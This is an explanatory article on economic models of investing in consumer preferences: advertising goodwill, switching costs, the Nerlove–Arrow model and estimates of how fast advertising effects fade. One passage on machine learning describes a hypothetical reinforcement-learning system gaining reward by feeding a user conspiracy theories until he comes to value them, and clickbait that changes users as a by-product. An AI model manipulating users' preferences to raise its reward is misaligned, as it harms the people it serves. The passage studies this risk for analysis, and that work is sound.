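# Advertising goodwill and switching costs as models of investing in consumer preferences

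## Preferences as an investment: the basic calculation

In economics, a firm invests in consumer preferences when it accepts less profit now to make customers more likely to buy from it later. Advertising is the case economists have studied longest. Introductory prices are another, since a cheap first bag of coffee can win a customer who pays the ordinary price afterwards. The major economists of the nineteenth century paid little or no attention to advertising, as Bagwell recounts in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (2003), partly because they typically assumed that buyers had fixed tastes and already knew every price and quality. Such buyers would have no reason to respond to an advertisement. Twentieth-century economists relaxed those assumptions, and by the 1960s some of them were analysing an advertising budget much as they would analyse the purchase of a machine.

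Suppose a seller has one regular customer and earns 10 today at the usual price. If he cuts the price, he earns 6 today, but the customer becomes more willing to buy in later periods. Whether he recovers the 4 he gave up depends on how much extra profit her greater willingness to buy brings in each period, how quickly that willingness fades, and how much he values later profit relative to profit today.

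### What a fading preference is worth

A preference stock is a customer's accumulated inclination toward the seller. Each period, a share δ of the stock (the depreciation rate) wears off and a share ρ = 1 − δ (the retention rate) remains. If δ is 0.1 and the seller adds nothing, a stock of 100 falls to 90, then 81, then 72.9. The half-life, the time it takes for half the stock to disappear without additions, is ln(0.5)/ln(ρ). This is 6.6 periods at ρ = 0.9 and 69 periods at ρ = 0.99, so a small increase in retention can lengthen the half-life about tenfold.

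*The Effects of Advertising on Intraindustry Shifts in Demand* (Grabowski, 1977) collects several reasons from the earlier literature why some of the inclination to buy should outlast the day of the sale or advertisement. Buyers are slow to change and respond only to repeated exposure. Consumers copy one another, and children copy their parents. Some people see an advertisement months before they need the product, and magazines stay in the house for weeks. None of these reasons implies that the effect should shrink by the same percentage every period. Economists borrowed that assumption from the theory of physical capital and keep it largely because it makes the mathematics and statistics manageable. A preference that held steady for a year and then collapsed would require a different calculation.

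The seller must also compare profits that arrive at different dates. A unit of profit next period is worth less to him than a unit today, if only because he could lend today's unit at interest. The discount factor γ is the value today of one unit that arrives next period; at an interest rate of r per period, γ = 1/(1 + r). A unit that arrives two periods from now is worth γ² today, and so on. The present value of a stream of future profits is the sum of those profits, each discounted in this way.

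Now suppose that one unit of preference stock adds m to profit per period, starting next period. Next period's gain has a present value of γm. By the period after that, only the share ρ of the unit survives, so the gain is ρm, and it arrives one period later still, which makes it worth γ(γρ)m today. Each further term is smaller than the one before by the same factor γρ, because one more period of fading and one more period of waiting have gone by:

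V = γm + γ(γρ)m + γ(γρ)²m + …

This is a geometric series. Multiply it by γρ and every term moves one place along, so V − γρV leaves only the first term, γm. Hence

V = γm / (1 − γρ).

The investment pays when it costs less than V today. An equivalent form replaces γ and ρ with the interest rate r and the depreciation rate δ, giving V = m/(r + δ). Depreciation has the same effect as a higher interest rate, so a preference that fades by 10 percent per period is worth as much to a seller who faces 5 percent interest as a permanent preference is to a seller who faces 15 percent.

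The table gives the value of one unit of stock when m = 1, for a patient seller and a less patient one.

| Retention rate ρ | Half-life in periods | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 49.7 | 8.3 |
| 1 (never fades) | none | 99 | 9 |

If the price cut buys one unit of stock, the patient seller should make it at a retention rate of 0.9, because he gives up 4 and gets about 9 in present value. At 0.5 he gets only about 2 and should leave his price unchanged. Low patience also limits the value of high retention, and vice versa. At γ = 0.9, even a preference that never fades is worth only 9, slightly less than the patient seller gets at a retention rate of 0.9, where the preference has a half-life of under seven periods. With ρ at 0.9, the seller breaks even at an interest rate of 15 percent per period. At γ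 = 0 the investment is worth nothing, whatever m and ρ are, so a seller who counts only today's profit takes the 10.

The discount factor and the retention rate must refer to the same length of time, which is easy to overlook when one comes from a finance department and the other from a marketing study. At a discount factor of 0.99 per week, a reward one year away is worth about 59 percent of its face value. At a retention rate of 0.9 per week, less than half a percent of the stock remains after a year.

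### When the simple rule needs correcting

The formula assumes that the gains continue forever, but for many sellers they end when a lease expires, a patent runs out or the customer moves away. With n periods of gains left, the value falls to V × (1 − (γρ)ⁿ). In the running example, with γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.9, six remaining periods bring in 4.54, which exceeds the cost of 4, but five bring in only 3.98. The same price cut therefore stops being a good investment as the end approaches.

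The formula also treats m as constant, whereas the hundredth advertisement presumably does less than the first. Artzrouni and Cassagnard (2010) solve the problem with both a fixed horizon and diminishing returns in *The Discrete Nerlove-Arrow Model*, named after the standard model of advertising goodwill. The same rule then applies to each additional unit. If even the first unit of goodwill costs more than its m/(r + δ), the firm should buy none and let any existing goodwill decay. Otherwise, given enough time, it should build up the stock until the next unit would no longer earn back its price, hold it there, and let it run down as the end approaches. In their numerical example, with 30 percent depreciation and 25 percent interest over eight periods, a firm that begins with little goodwill spends in the first five periods and not at all in the last three.

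In the same example, when Artzrouni and Cassagnard raised every outlay to 130 percent of its best level, the firm still got 99.1 percent of the maximum payoff. When they cut every outlay to 70 percent, it got 98.8 percent. They did not test how general this is. If it holds widely, a firm can badly misjudge how much to advertise and hardly notice, which is a reason to be careful about inferring the true value of goodwill from what firms choose to spend.

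The investment is also risky, because the seller gives up the 4 for certain but may never get the return. *Optimum Advertising and Goodwill under Uncertainty* adds random advertising effects and random forgetting to the goodwill model. It calls advertising a "risky investment" in goodwill and concludes that risk-averse firms will advertise less. Even a seller who is indifferent to risk has to weight the return by its probability. If the price cut either wins the customer over or does nothing, and success is worth 9.1, the cost of 4 is justified only when the chance of success is above 44 percent.

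Most of this does not appear in ordinary accounts. They record advertising as an expense of the current year, but Bagwell points out that a true measure of profit would treat it as intangible capital that depreciates. The accounts therefore show only that the seller who earned 6 made less that day than the one who earned 10.

### Taste, information and the cost of leaving

Nothing in the formula mentions liking. The symbol m stands for extra profit, and a seller can raise it without changing what anybody wants.

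Suppose a customer buys coffee at a discount in March and is still buying it from the same seller at full price in June. Her purchases would look the same under each of three explanations. Her taste may have changed, so that she now enjoys a dark roast she would have found bitter in February. She may always have wanted fresh beans and learned from the first bag that this seller has them, in which case the seller gave her information without changing what she wants. Or she may have bought a machine that takes only this seller's capsules, so that going elsewhere would mean paying for another machine.

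Economists have argued about the first two possibilities for most of a century. According to what Bagwell calls the persuasive view, dominant until the 1950s, advertising changes tastes and creates loyalty to brands that may differ very little. The informative view, which economists of the Chicago School developed in the 1960s, holds that advertising tells people about the existence, price and quality of products they would otherwise have to search for. The two views lead to different predictions about prices. Persuaded customers should become less sensitive to price, which lets the firm charge more, while informed customers should become more sensitive because they can compare offers more easily.

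It was still difficult to get an answer from market data. Lester Telser argued in 1964 that if advertising shelters a brand from its rivals, heavily advertised goods should have stable market shares. Among foods, soaps and cosmetics, he found that the more heavily advertised goods had less stable shares. William Comanor and Thomas Wilson then found, in a sample of 41 industries, that those which advertised more also earned higher profits, as the persuasive view would predict. But firms with high profit margins gain more from each extra sale and so have more reason to advertise, so the profits may have caused the advertising. Bagwell concludes from the whole literature that no single view fits every setting.

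Another school holds that even an advertisement with no information can work without changing tastes. George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed in 1977 that people have stable wants for things such as prestige, and that advertising makes a product yield more of them. A heavily advertised watch gives its owner more of the prestige she already wanted. This view is coherent, and it saves economists from judging a person by two different sets of preferences. It is also hard to refute, because a general enough want can explain almost any change in behaviour. If someone comes to love dark roast, one can always say that she wanted pleasure all along. In what follows, a change of taste means a change in how a person ranks the actual options in front of her while her information and switching costs stay the same.

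Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces switching costs to investments a customer makes in one seller and would have to repeat with any other. A customer who switches may have to close one bank account and open another, learn a new software package, or start again from zero in a frequent-flyer programme. These costs give the seller power over prices after the first purchase, so firms compete for that purchase with introductory offers. As before, the firm spends 4 to attract the customer, then collects m from her once she faces a switching cost. Klemperer also notes that brand loyalty often has effects equivalent to those of switching costs. A shopper who would miss her usual brand loses something by changing, just as she would if she had to pay a fee, and many models combine losses of money, effort and liking into one number, the switching cost s.

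Sometimes, though, purchase records can rule out some explanations. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, compared three explanations for why shoppers keep buying what they bought before: loyalty, the cost of searching, and learning about the product. Their data fitted only the loyalty explanation. They add that the explanations imply different pricing incentives for firms and different market prices, so a firm that misidentifies the mechanism will also set the wrong price.

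The mechanism also affects ρ. A customer with a capsule machine is tied to the seller only until a rival offers her a free replacement, and then the whole stock can be lost at once. Her knowledge that the beans are fresh lasts as long as she remembers it and it remains true. A taste for dark roast may last longest, but she can satisfy it at any shop that sells dark roast, so the seller who paid to create it earns m only to the extent that she has come to like his coffee in particular.

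### The same sum in machine learning

The calculation bears on artificial intelligence because developers train some systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and is adjusted toward whatever yields the most total reward. Sutton and Barto's textbook explains in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that actions affect later situations and rewards as well as the immediate reward. If an action can change the user, and the user's later behaviour determines the reward, then the user's inclinations are a preference stock and the discount factor γ plays the same role as it does for the seller. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a small example. A system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories, which he dislikes at first but values once they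 have won him over. The first showing yields a reward of −100 and each later one yields +100, so influencing him breaks even after two steps and produces a net gain from the third. The example has no discounting, and Bob returns to his old self whenever the system stops, so the stock needs constant upkeep. As with the seller, influence is worthwhile only if the later gain exceeds the reward given up to get it. This can happen without anyone intending it. Setting γ to zero removes the incentive to give up reward now for more later, but an action with an immediate reward can still change people as a by-product. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises engagement now and leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations later.

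## The Nerlove–Arrow model of advertising goodwill

So far the seller has had one chance to buy a customer's preference at a known cost. But a firm that advertises every week has to decide how large a stock of preference to hold and how much to spend replacing what wears off. Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow developed the standard model of this decision in 1962. It extends an older rule for setting advertising when the advertising affects only current sales.

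### The static rule

Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner published the older rule in 1954 for a monopolist that chooses a price and an advertising budget. Bagwell's derivation starts with the price. Let η be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The firm maximizes profit when its margin is a fraction 1/η of its price, so if η = 2, it charges 10 for something that costs 5 to make.

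Now suppose the firm raises its advertising budget by 1 percent and sales go up by 0.1 percent, which is to say that the advertising elasticity is 0.1. Half of the extra revenue is margin, so the firm gains 0.05 percent of its revenue. It should go on raising the budget until another 1 percent costs as much as it brings in, and that happens when the budget equals 5 percent of revenue. In general,

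advertising / sales = advertising elasticity / price elasticity.

If customers were twice as sensitive to price, the margin would be half as large and the firm should spend only 2.5 percent. Bagwell notes that the rule also gives a formal basis for the earlier doubt about whether advertising causes high profits or high profits lead firms to advertise.

### Goodwill as a capital stock

The static rule has no place for an advertisement that still sells something next month. Nerlove and Arrow added one by letting sales depend on goodwill, G, which past advertising has built. If a is advertising spending per year, goodwill changes at the rate

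dG/dt = a − δG.

Nerlove and Arrow measured goodwill in money, so a dollar of advertising adds a dollar of goodwill. Buratto, Grosset and Viscolani (2005), in *Linear models and advertising*, point out that the standard model of economic growth uses the same equation for physical capital. Sales depend on goodwill, the price and things the firm cannot control, such as consumers' incomes, population size and the prices of substitutes (Huang, Leng and Liang, 2012, *Recent Developments in Dynamic Advertising Research*).

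Time is continuous here, so δ is a rate that applies at every instant. With δ = 0.5 a year, a stock that nobody maintains loses 39 percent in a year rather than 50, because the daily loss shrinks as the stock does. Its half-life is ln 2/δ, or 1.4 years.

The firm chooses its price and advertising at every moment to maximise the present value of profit at the interest rate r. Price affects current sales but not future goodwill, so the firm charges the price that maximises current profit, with the same margin of 1/η as before. The profit it then earns, before paying for advertising, is π(G).

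To find the best stock, imagine that the firm spends one extra dollar on advertising now. A year later about 1 − δ of the extra goodwill remains, so the firm can spend 1 − δ less than it had planned and be back on its original path. In next year's money it has paid 1 + r and saved 1 − δ. Holding one more dollar of goodwill for a year therefore costs r + δ, and what the firm gets in return is the extra profit from that dollar, π′(G). It should add goodwill as long as the return exceeds the cost, and stop at the level G* where

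π′(G*) = r + δ.

This is the investment rule V = m/(r + δ) again, with the cost of a unit set at 1 and m allowed to fall as the stock grows.

The rest is substitution. Let ε be the goodwill elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when goodwill rises by 1 percent. One more dollar of goodwill then raises annual revenue at a given price by ε × sales/G, and the firm keeps the fraction 1/η of that as margin. (It may also adjust its price slightly, but at the best price a slight adjustment has no effect on profit.) So π′(G) = ε × sales/(ηG). Setting this equal to r + δ and rearranging gives

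G*/sales = ε / (η(r + δ)).

To keep the stock at G*, the firm only has to replace what wears off, so a* = δG*, and

advertising / sales = (ε/η) × δ/(r + δ).

### What durability does to the budget

The table applies these formulas to a firm with ε = 0.1, η = 2 and an interest rate of 5 percent a year.

| Depreciation rate δ per year | Half-life | Goodwill as a share of annual sales | Yearly advertising as a share of sales |
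|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 weeks | 1% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 9% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 33% | 3.3% |
| 0.05 | 13.9 years | 50% | 2.5% |

When goodwill fades within weeks, the firm spends almost exactly the amount given by the static rule. At δ = 0.05 it holds more than five times as much goodwill relative to sales as at δ = 0.5, but spends only slightly more than half as much each year. Real brands could fall anywhere in the table, so a brand's position has to be measured.

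The stock is larger when goodwill fades slowly because each dollar of it earns for longer. The yearly budget is smaller because more of the cost of holding goodwill is interest on money the firm has already spent. That total cost, (r + δ)G*, is 5 percent of sales in every row. At δ = 0.5, ten elevenths of it is replacement and the rest is interest, while at δ = 0.05 the two parts are equal. A firm with more durable goodwill therefore spends more at the start. A new firm with δ = 0.05 must put half a year's revenue into goodwill before its budget falls to the level in the last row, compared with about a month's revenue for a rival with δ = 0.5. If the interest rate were zero, both would spend 5 percent of sales on replacement.

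These are shares of sales, and sales depend on goodwill. If the elasticities and the unit cost of production stay constant, the firm with δ = 0.05 sells about 21 percent more than it would with δ = 0.5 and spends about a third fewer dollars on advertising. Someone who compared the two firms' current advertising budgets would probably misjudge which one has more invested in its customers' preferences.

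### Jumping to the target, or building up to it

Nerlove and Arrow assumed that a dollar of advertising always buys the same amount of goodwill, however much the firm spends at once. A firm below its target stock G* therefore buys all the missing goodwill immediately, because waiting would lose profit and spreading the purchase over time would not make it cheaper. It then spends δG* a year to maintain the stock. A firm that starts above G* cannot sell the excess, so it stops advertising until its goodwill decays to G*. If it starts at twice G*, this takes one half-life, which is 1.4 years at δ = 0.5 and almost 14 years at δ = 0.05.

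A real firm cannot buy goodwill worth half a year's revenue in one afternoon, because the best advertising slots run out and the tenth message that day reaches people who have already seen nine. In 1970 John Gould analysed advertising whose marginal cost rises with the amount the firm buys at once. Viscolani (2007), in *On optimal advertising policies and equilibria*, models the same idea differently. There, advertising adds to goodwill at a rate proportional to the square root of spending, so the firm must spend four times as much to double that rate.

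With rising marginal costs, the firm compares the cost of its last unit of advertising with the value of the goodwill that unit adds. Buratto and colleagues solve a case with quadratic advertising costs and diminishing returns to goodwill. An extra unit of goodwill is worth more when the stock is small, so the firm advertises heavily at first, then reduces its spending as the stock grows until it only replaces the goodwill that decays. Feinberg (1992), in *Pulsing Policies for Aggregate Advertising Models*, describes such a start-up period as an ordinary feature of the optimal policy, citing Gould among others. The result does not depend on continuous time, since according to *A Note on Optimal and Near Optimal Price and Advertising Strategies*, Ulf Welam's later discrete-time analysis is equivalent to Gould's.

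There is a catch in the upkeep result, which shows up in a simpler case that Grosset and Viscolani solve in *Optimal advertising in a segmented market under different media choices*. Costs are again quadratic, ka²/2, but now every unit of goodwill adds the same profit m however large the stock already is. A unit is then always worth m/(r + δ), and the firm advertises at the constant rate

a = m / (k(r + δ)).

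If δ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, this rate rises by a factor of 5.5. The firm now advertises more each year when preferences are more durable, because additional goodwill remains valuable as the stock grows. In the earlier table ε was 0.1, so returns diminished quickly and the firm had little reason to go much beyond its target. Greater durability raises the optimal stock in both cases, but it lowers the yearly budget only if returns diminish quickly enough.

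The same solution implies that goodwill approaches its final level slowly when δ is low. A firm that starts with no goodwill reaches the fraction 1 − e^(−δt) of its final stock after t years. After five years that is 92 percent at δ = 0.5 and 22 percent at δ = 0.05, although the firm with the lower δ has much more goodwill by then in absolute terms.

Building goodwill early also makes sense only if it earns something every day. Before a product launch it earns nothing, and goodwill bought too early partly fades before the launch. *The Stochastic Goodwill Problem* (Marinelli, 2005) solves this case with constant marginal costs and a cap on the rate of advertising. Suppose a dollar of goodwill is worth v dollars on launch day. A dollar spent τ years earlier leaves goodwill worth v × e^(−δτ) on that day and has cost e^(rτ) with interest. The firm should therefore wait until ln(v)/(r + δ) years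 before the launch and then advertise at the maximum rate. With v = 1.5 and r = 0.05, it starts about nine months before the launch if δ = 0.5 and about four years before if δ = 0.05.

### When sales saturate

M. L. Vidale and H. B. Wolfe had published a different model in 1957. As Buratto and colleagues recount, they observed that sales decline when advertising stops, and that sales rise under a sustained campaign but may eventually level off. They wrote the equation for sales S directly, with no goodwill in between:

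dS/dt = θa(1 − S/M) − δS.

Here M is the most sales the market can absorb, and θ is the response to advertising in a market with no customers yet. As S approaches M, more of the advertising reaches people who already buy. If M is very large, the saturation term disappears and the equation reduces to Nerlove and Arrow's, with sales proportional to goodwill.

Let x = S/M be the share of potential sales that the firm has. To hold x steady it must spend

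a = (δM/θ) × x/(1 − x).

If holding half the market costs 1 unit a year, then 80 percent costs 4, 90 percent costs 9 and 99 percent costs 99. Without saturation, holding 99 percent would cost about twice as much as holding half.

The best policy again has a target. *Optimal Control of the Vidale-Wolfe Advertising Model* solves the problem over a finite period with constant marginal costs. The firm moves to the target as fast as it can, in one burst if nothing limits its spending, stays there, and leaves only to meet whatever final market share it has set itself. When there is no final date, the substitution that works for goodwill also gives the target share here. If each unit of sales earns m before advertising,

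mθ = δ/(1 − x)² + r/(1 − x).

With mθ = 2 and r = 0.05, the firm should hold 49 percent of potential sales at δ = 0.5 and 83 percent at δ = 0.05. Yearly advertising at the lower δ is about half as large. Saturation is another form of diminishing returns, and in this example slower decay again leads to a larger stock that takes less advertising to maintain.

Vidale and Wolfe's version also has a practical advantage. Viscolani notes that market share can be measured in real markets, whereas a stock of goodwill can only be inferred.

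### Uncertain goodwill

The model so far assumes that the firm knows how its advertising will affect goodwill. Marinelli distinguishes three sources of uncertainty. First, goodwill can change for reasons unrelated to the firm's actions. Second, people who know the product can change their minds about it or talk to others, which causes larger fluctuations when goodwill is high. Third, advertising can work better or worse than expected, and this uncertainty grows with spending.

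In the launch problem, if the firm's reward and costs are both linear, it should begin advertising on the same date as it would without uncertainty. Such a firm cares only about average goodwill on launch day, and the noise doesn't change that average.

Giordano and Yurchenko-Tytarenko (2021), in *Optimal control in linear-quadratic stochastic advertising models with memory*, reach a similar result with more realistic noise, in which good periods tend to follow good periods. Advertising costs are quadratic in their model, but the reward is still proportional to final goodwill, so the firm can set its entire advertising schedule before the campaign begins and has no reason to revise it when goodwill is higher or lower than expected.

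Aversion to risk changes the optimum, and a one-day example shows how. Let each dollar of advertising return v dollars on average, with a standard deviation of σ dollars, and let the firm subtract b/2 times the variance of its profit from the expected amount. It then maximises va − a − (b/2)σ²a², which gives

a = (v − 1)/(bσ²).

Doubling the firm's risk aversion halves its advertising budget, and doubling the standard deviation of advertising's effectiveness cuts the budget to a quarter. Outside uncertainty doesn't change the budget if its variance is the same whatever the firm spends. A cautious firm therefore has reason to cut its advertising when it doubts that the advertising works, but much less reason to do so just because its market is volatile.

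In its full dynamic analysis, *Optimum Advertising and Goodwill under Uncertainty* also finds that risk-seeking firms advertise more. It finds that strong risk aversion and rapid forgetting both lead to the "standard competitive result in advertising", which in textbook perfect competition is no advertising.

Results like these show the direction of the effect but provide little information about its size. Marinelli notes the lack of empirical work on what determines the uncertainty in goodwill, and he based the form of his noise terms partly on the work of earlier theorists.

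### What the model takes for granted

Nerlove and Arrow summarize the effects of past advertising in one number, goodwill. Buratto and colleagues mention that later writers have interpreted this number as sales, product awareness, and the highest price a buyer would pay. The mathematics is the same for all three. Grosset and Viscolani give each market segment its own goodwill. This changes how much the firm spends on each segment and which medium it should choose, but a unit of goodwill is still worth its marginal profit divided by r + δ.

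The model's timing is also simpler than in reality, because goodwill rises as soon as the firm spends and then decays at a constant proportional rate. Giordano and Yurchenko-Tytarenko object that many empirical studies find that advertising takes effect over several weeks to several months. A lag delays the return, so a firm that ignores it will overvalue its advertising, and the error matters most when the firm is impatient or the selling season is short. The firm in the model also knows ε, η and δ from the start, without having to learn them by experiment.

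The original model leaves out rivals' responses. Viscolani describes a model in which a firm's market share depends on its goodwill relative to that of its rivals. If every firm doubles its goodwill, market shares stay the same, but each firm has a larger stock to maintain. Buratto and colleagues discuss another variant, in which a competitor's advertising makes the firm's goodwill decay faster. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a rival who raises the depreciation rate δ from 0.05 to 0.1 reduces the value of a unit of goodwill by a third. Because depreciation in this variant depends partly on competition, a firm that attributed it only to consumers' forgetting would misjudge what happens when a rival enters or leaves.

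In the Nerlove–Arrow model, price does not affect goodwill. A firm that charged less than the price that maximises current profit would give up profit without gaining goodwill, so the model cannot explain introductory offers. Huang and colleagues describe a variant by Gila Fruchter in which buyers take a high price as a sign of quality. A higher price then increases goodwill, which gives the firm a reason to charge more.

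Finally, consumers in the model respond only to current goodwill and the current price, without considering what the product will cost once they have come to like it. This assumption matters little if η is constant, because the price then stays the same as goodwill grows. It matters more in an example that Bagwell uses to represent persuasive advertising, where advertising multiplies each buyer's willingness to pay by a factor g. If willingness to pay is spread evenly from 0 to 1 before any advertising and the product costs 0.2 to make, the most profitable price is (g + 0.2)/2. Advertising that raises g from 1 to 1.5 therefore raises the price from 0.60 to 0.85. Buyers who expected this increase might give the advertisement less weight or avoid it, and the firm would then gain less goodwill per dollar of advertising than the equation predicts.

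## How fast advertising effects fade and whether they pay

In the Nerlove–Arrow model, the amount of goodwill worth holding depends on δ, the rate at which goodwill decays, which a firm cannot observe. Since the 1960s, economists have tried to estimate it from sales records. Early estimates implied that an advertisement's effect took a year or more to fall by half, while later ones put the half-life at two or three months. Much of the change came from correcting estimates that had credited past advertising with sales that had other causes.

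### Estimating retention from sales

Suppose that sales S in week t depend on that week's advertising a and on what remains of the effect of earlier advertising:

Sₜ = c + b(aₜ + ρaₜ₋₁ + ρ²aₜ₋₂ + …) + eₜ.

Here c is what the firm would sell without advertising, b is what a unit of advertising adds in its first week, and e stands for every other influence on sales. The list of past weeks never ends, so nobody can put all of it into a regression. The economist L. M. Koyck published a way round this in 1954. Write the same equation for the week before, multiply it by ρ, and subtract it from the original. All the older advertising cancels:

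Sₜ = c(1 − ρ) + baₜ + ρSₜ₋₁ + (eₜ − ρeₜ₋₁).

A researcher can estimate the retention rate, the share of advertising's effect that carries over from one week to the next, by regressing sales on current advertising and the previous week's sales. The retention rate is the coefficient on the previous week's sales. *Assessing the effect of advertising expenditures upon sales* (Gallego, Suárez-García and colleagues, 2018) points out that the Nerlove–Arrow model in discrete time is a Koyck model, so the same coefficient also estimates 1 − δ, where δ is the weekly rate at which goodwill depreciates.

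If the coefficient ρ is 0.9, the half-life is 6.6 weeks and almost nothing remains after a year. The total effect over all weeks is b/(1 − ρ), ten times the first week's effect b, so a firm that measured only the first week would miss nine tenths of the campaign's effect.

The subtraction puts last week's error into the new error term, and that error also helped to determine last week's sales. If the errors are independent from week to week, an ordinary regression will therefore underestimate ρ. Fry, Broadbent and Dixon (1999), in *Estimating Advertising Half-life and the Data Interval Bias*, simulated four years of daily sales with known half-lives of between two days and 24 weeks, then added the sales up into weekly or four-weekly totals. When the true half-life was long, the Koyck regression underestimated it, and it sometimes produced a negative retention rate, which makes no sense. They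 got better results by computing the advertising stock for each of many possible half-lives and keeping the half-life that best fitted the sales.

### The Lydia Pinkham records

The first important evidence that advertising has lasting effects came from data on the Lydia Pinkham company, which sold a herbal medicine. Yoo and Mandhachitara report in *Estimating Advertising Effects on Sales in a Competitive Setting* that a court case made public the company's yearly sales and advertising spending for 1907 to 1960. The company advertised unusually heavily, spending an average of $0.94 million a year, about half of its average yearly sales of $1.84 million.

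Kristian Palda fitted Koyck's equation to the Lydia Pinkham records in 1964. Caines, Sethi and Brotherton (1977), in *Impulse Response Identification and Causality Detection for the Lydia-Pinkham Data*, report his coefficients as 0.537 on current advertising and 0.628 on the previous year's sales. By these estimates, an extra dollar of advertising added 54 cents of sales in the same year and $1.44 in total. The effect faded by 37 percent a year, a half-life of 1.5 years. The last dollar of advertising could not have paid for itself through first-year sales alone at any profit margin. Counting later sales and ignoring interest, it paid for itself if the company kept more than 69 cents of each extra dollar of revenue before deducting advertising costs.

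Darral Clarke and John McCann doubted that the effect lasted so long. Suppose advertising works only in the year in which it appears, but the other influences on sales persist, so that eₜ = φeₜ₋₁ + uₜ, where u is new each year. Koyck's subtraction, with φ in place of ρ, then gives

Sₜ = c(1 − φ) + baₜ − φbaₜ₋₁ + φSₜ₋₁ + uₜ.

Last year's sales still predict this year's, with a coefficient of φ, even though the advertising has no lasting effect. The only visible difference from Koyck's equation is a negative coefficient on last year's advertising. Negative coefficients appeared when researchers added past advertising to the Pinkham regressions, which made Clarke and McCann suspicious. Their model gave a larger immediate effect, 0.642, and a shorter carryover than Palda's.

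Franklin Houston and Doyle Weiss replied that the data contained both persistent errors and important carryover effects, though not necessarily of Koyck's type. They also interpreted the coefficient on past sales differently, as the share of customers who buy again out of habit.

Caines and colleagues then found that past sales did not improve forecasts of advertising, which they took as evidence that influence ran only from advertising to sales. They had no standard errors for this result and acknowledged that such a test cannot rule out a third factor affecting both series. Bhattacharyya (1982), in *Lydia Pinkham Data Remodelled*, used monthly figures and found the opposite. Past sales helped to forecast advertising, past advertising did not help to forecast sales, and he found no memory effect. Because half a century of records from one heavy advertiser could support all these conclusions,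 a good fit to Koyck's equation is weak evidence that advertising has lasting effects.

### Why yearly data make advertising look durable

Other early estimates also implied slow fading. Bagwell reports that Palda, Yoram Peles and Lester Telser estimated depreciation rates of 15 to 50 percent a year for certain industries, or half-lives of about one to four years. Jean-Jacques Lambin's estimates for European brands varied widely and averaged around 50 percent.

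In 1976 Clarke reviewed studies of how long advertising affects sales and found that their estimates depended on how often the researchers observed sales. Yearly data made the effects look much longer-lasting than monthly or other short-interval data did, a distortion economists call data-interval bias. From the studies with shorter intervals, he concluded that advertising affects sales for 3 to 15 months.

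Estimates from yearly data can overstate how long advertising effects last. Suppose the true retention rate is 0.9 a week, advertising varies at random from week to week, and nothing else affects sales. Only 0.4 percent of an effect then survives for 52 weeks, but in a long enough record, a regression of yearly sales on that year's advertising and the previous year's sales gives a coefficient of 0.11 on the previous year's sales. This happens because December's advertising still sells goods in January and February, and the yearly advertising total does not show how much the firm spent in December. The previous year's sales are a rough guide to the goodwill left at the end of that year, so the regression gives them a positive weight. A researcher who reads 0.11 as a yearly retention rate will report a half-life of 16 weeks, about two and a half times the true one.

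Firms do not advertise at random, which can further distort estimates of how long consumers respond to advertising. *Recovering Measures of Advertising Carryover from Aggregate Data* describes the bias as a problem of missing information about the timing of advertising within each period. A researcher who has only the totals must make assumptions about that timing. Unless she models how the firm makes its advertising decisions, her assumptions will be wrong and the firm's habits will affect her estimate.

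Robert Leone's 1995 survey, *Generalizing What Is Known About Temporal Aggregation and Advertising Carryover*, corrected earlier results for the bias and found that advertising's effect typically has a duration of six to nine months. Fry and colleagues translate his results into half-lives of 7 to 12 weeks. The two ranges agree if "duration" means the time until about 90 percent of the effect has occurred, which takes 3.3 half-lives. Mistaking this duration for a half-life would make the effect seem more than three times as durable as it is.

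Data recorded at shorter intervals help researchers estimate how fast advertising effects fade. *Optimal Data Interval for Estimating Advertising Response* argues that very short intervals do not bias the estimates, and that the right interval depends on the timing of advertising exposures. Researchers used to think that the best interval was the time between a customer's purchases, and that much shorter intervals would create a bias of their own. Even a firm that has sales data only every four weeks can gain from daily advertising records. In simulations by Fry and colleagues, the method that built the advertising stock from daily data estimated its half-life most accurately.

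### Good products and well-timed campaigns

Weekly data do not solve the problem that worried Clarke and McCann. Suppose one soap sells about 200 boxes a year because it cleans well, while another sells about 100. The better soap has the larger advertising budget, but advertising has no effect on sales. Last year's sales and this year's budget are both imperfect clues to a soap's quality, so a regression that pools the two brands will give positive weight to each, and advertising will appear to have an effect that lasts for years.

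One remedy is to allow each firm its own normal level of sales. William Landes and Andrew Rosenfield did this with data on 417 firms for 1982 to 1986, and showed that ignoring these differences between firms makes the effects of advertising look too durable. Bagwell also cites work by Thomas, who allowed for differences between brands and found that the effects of soft drink and cigarette advertising depreciate by 80 percent or more a year, a half-life of five months at most. In the American car industry, Kwoka found that advertising had only a short-lived effect on a model's sales, while styling had a much longer one.

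Firms also choose when to advertise. If a toy maker always spends 5 percent of its expected sales on advertising, its advertising and sales will rise together every December, even if the advertising has no effect. A regression that ignores the season will attribute the Christmas increase in sales to advertising. Accurate forecasts don't establish whether advertising raises sales either. The model that Gallego and colleagues fitted to a fast-food chain's weekly sales had nearly the same average forecasting error when the method was free to choose its explanatory variables (4.62 percent) as when it was forced to include the advertising ones (4.59 percent).

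Even with perfect controls, a single retention rate can combine two processes. People may remember an advertisement for several weeks, or it may lead them to buy the brand once, and that purchase may make them more likely to buy it again, an effect called state dependence. A firm that only wants to know the total return can treat the two alike, but the distinction matters for measuring how long the message alone affects people.

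### Television advertising for 288 brands

In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) applied the same method to 288 established brands of packaged consumer goods, all among the 500 best-selling in their American retail data. They combined weekly sales from 12,671 stores between 2010 and 2014 with records of television advertising in each local market. They measured advertising in gross rating points. One point is equivalent to 1 percent of the television households in a market seeing an advertisement once.

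To isolate the causal effect of advertising, they relied on how firms buy television time. Advertisers buy as much as 80 percent of it well in advance, often in bulk. Later they choose among the remaining slots, whose prices and availability differ between cities. A brand may therefore run more commercials in one city than another for reasons unrelated to local demand, or run them a week earlier than it would have liked.

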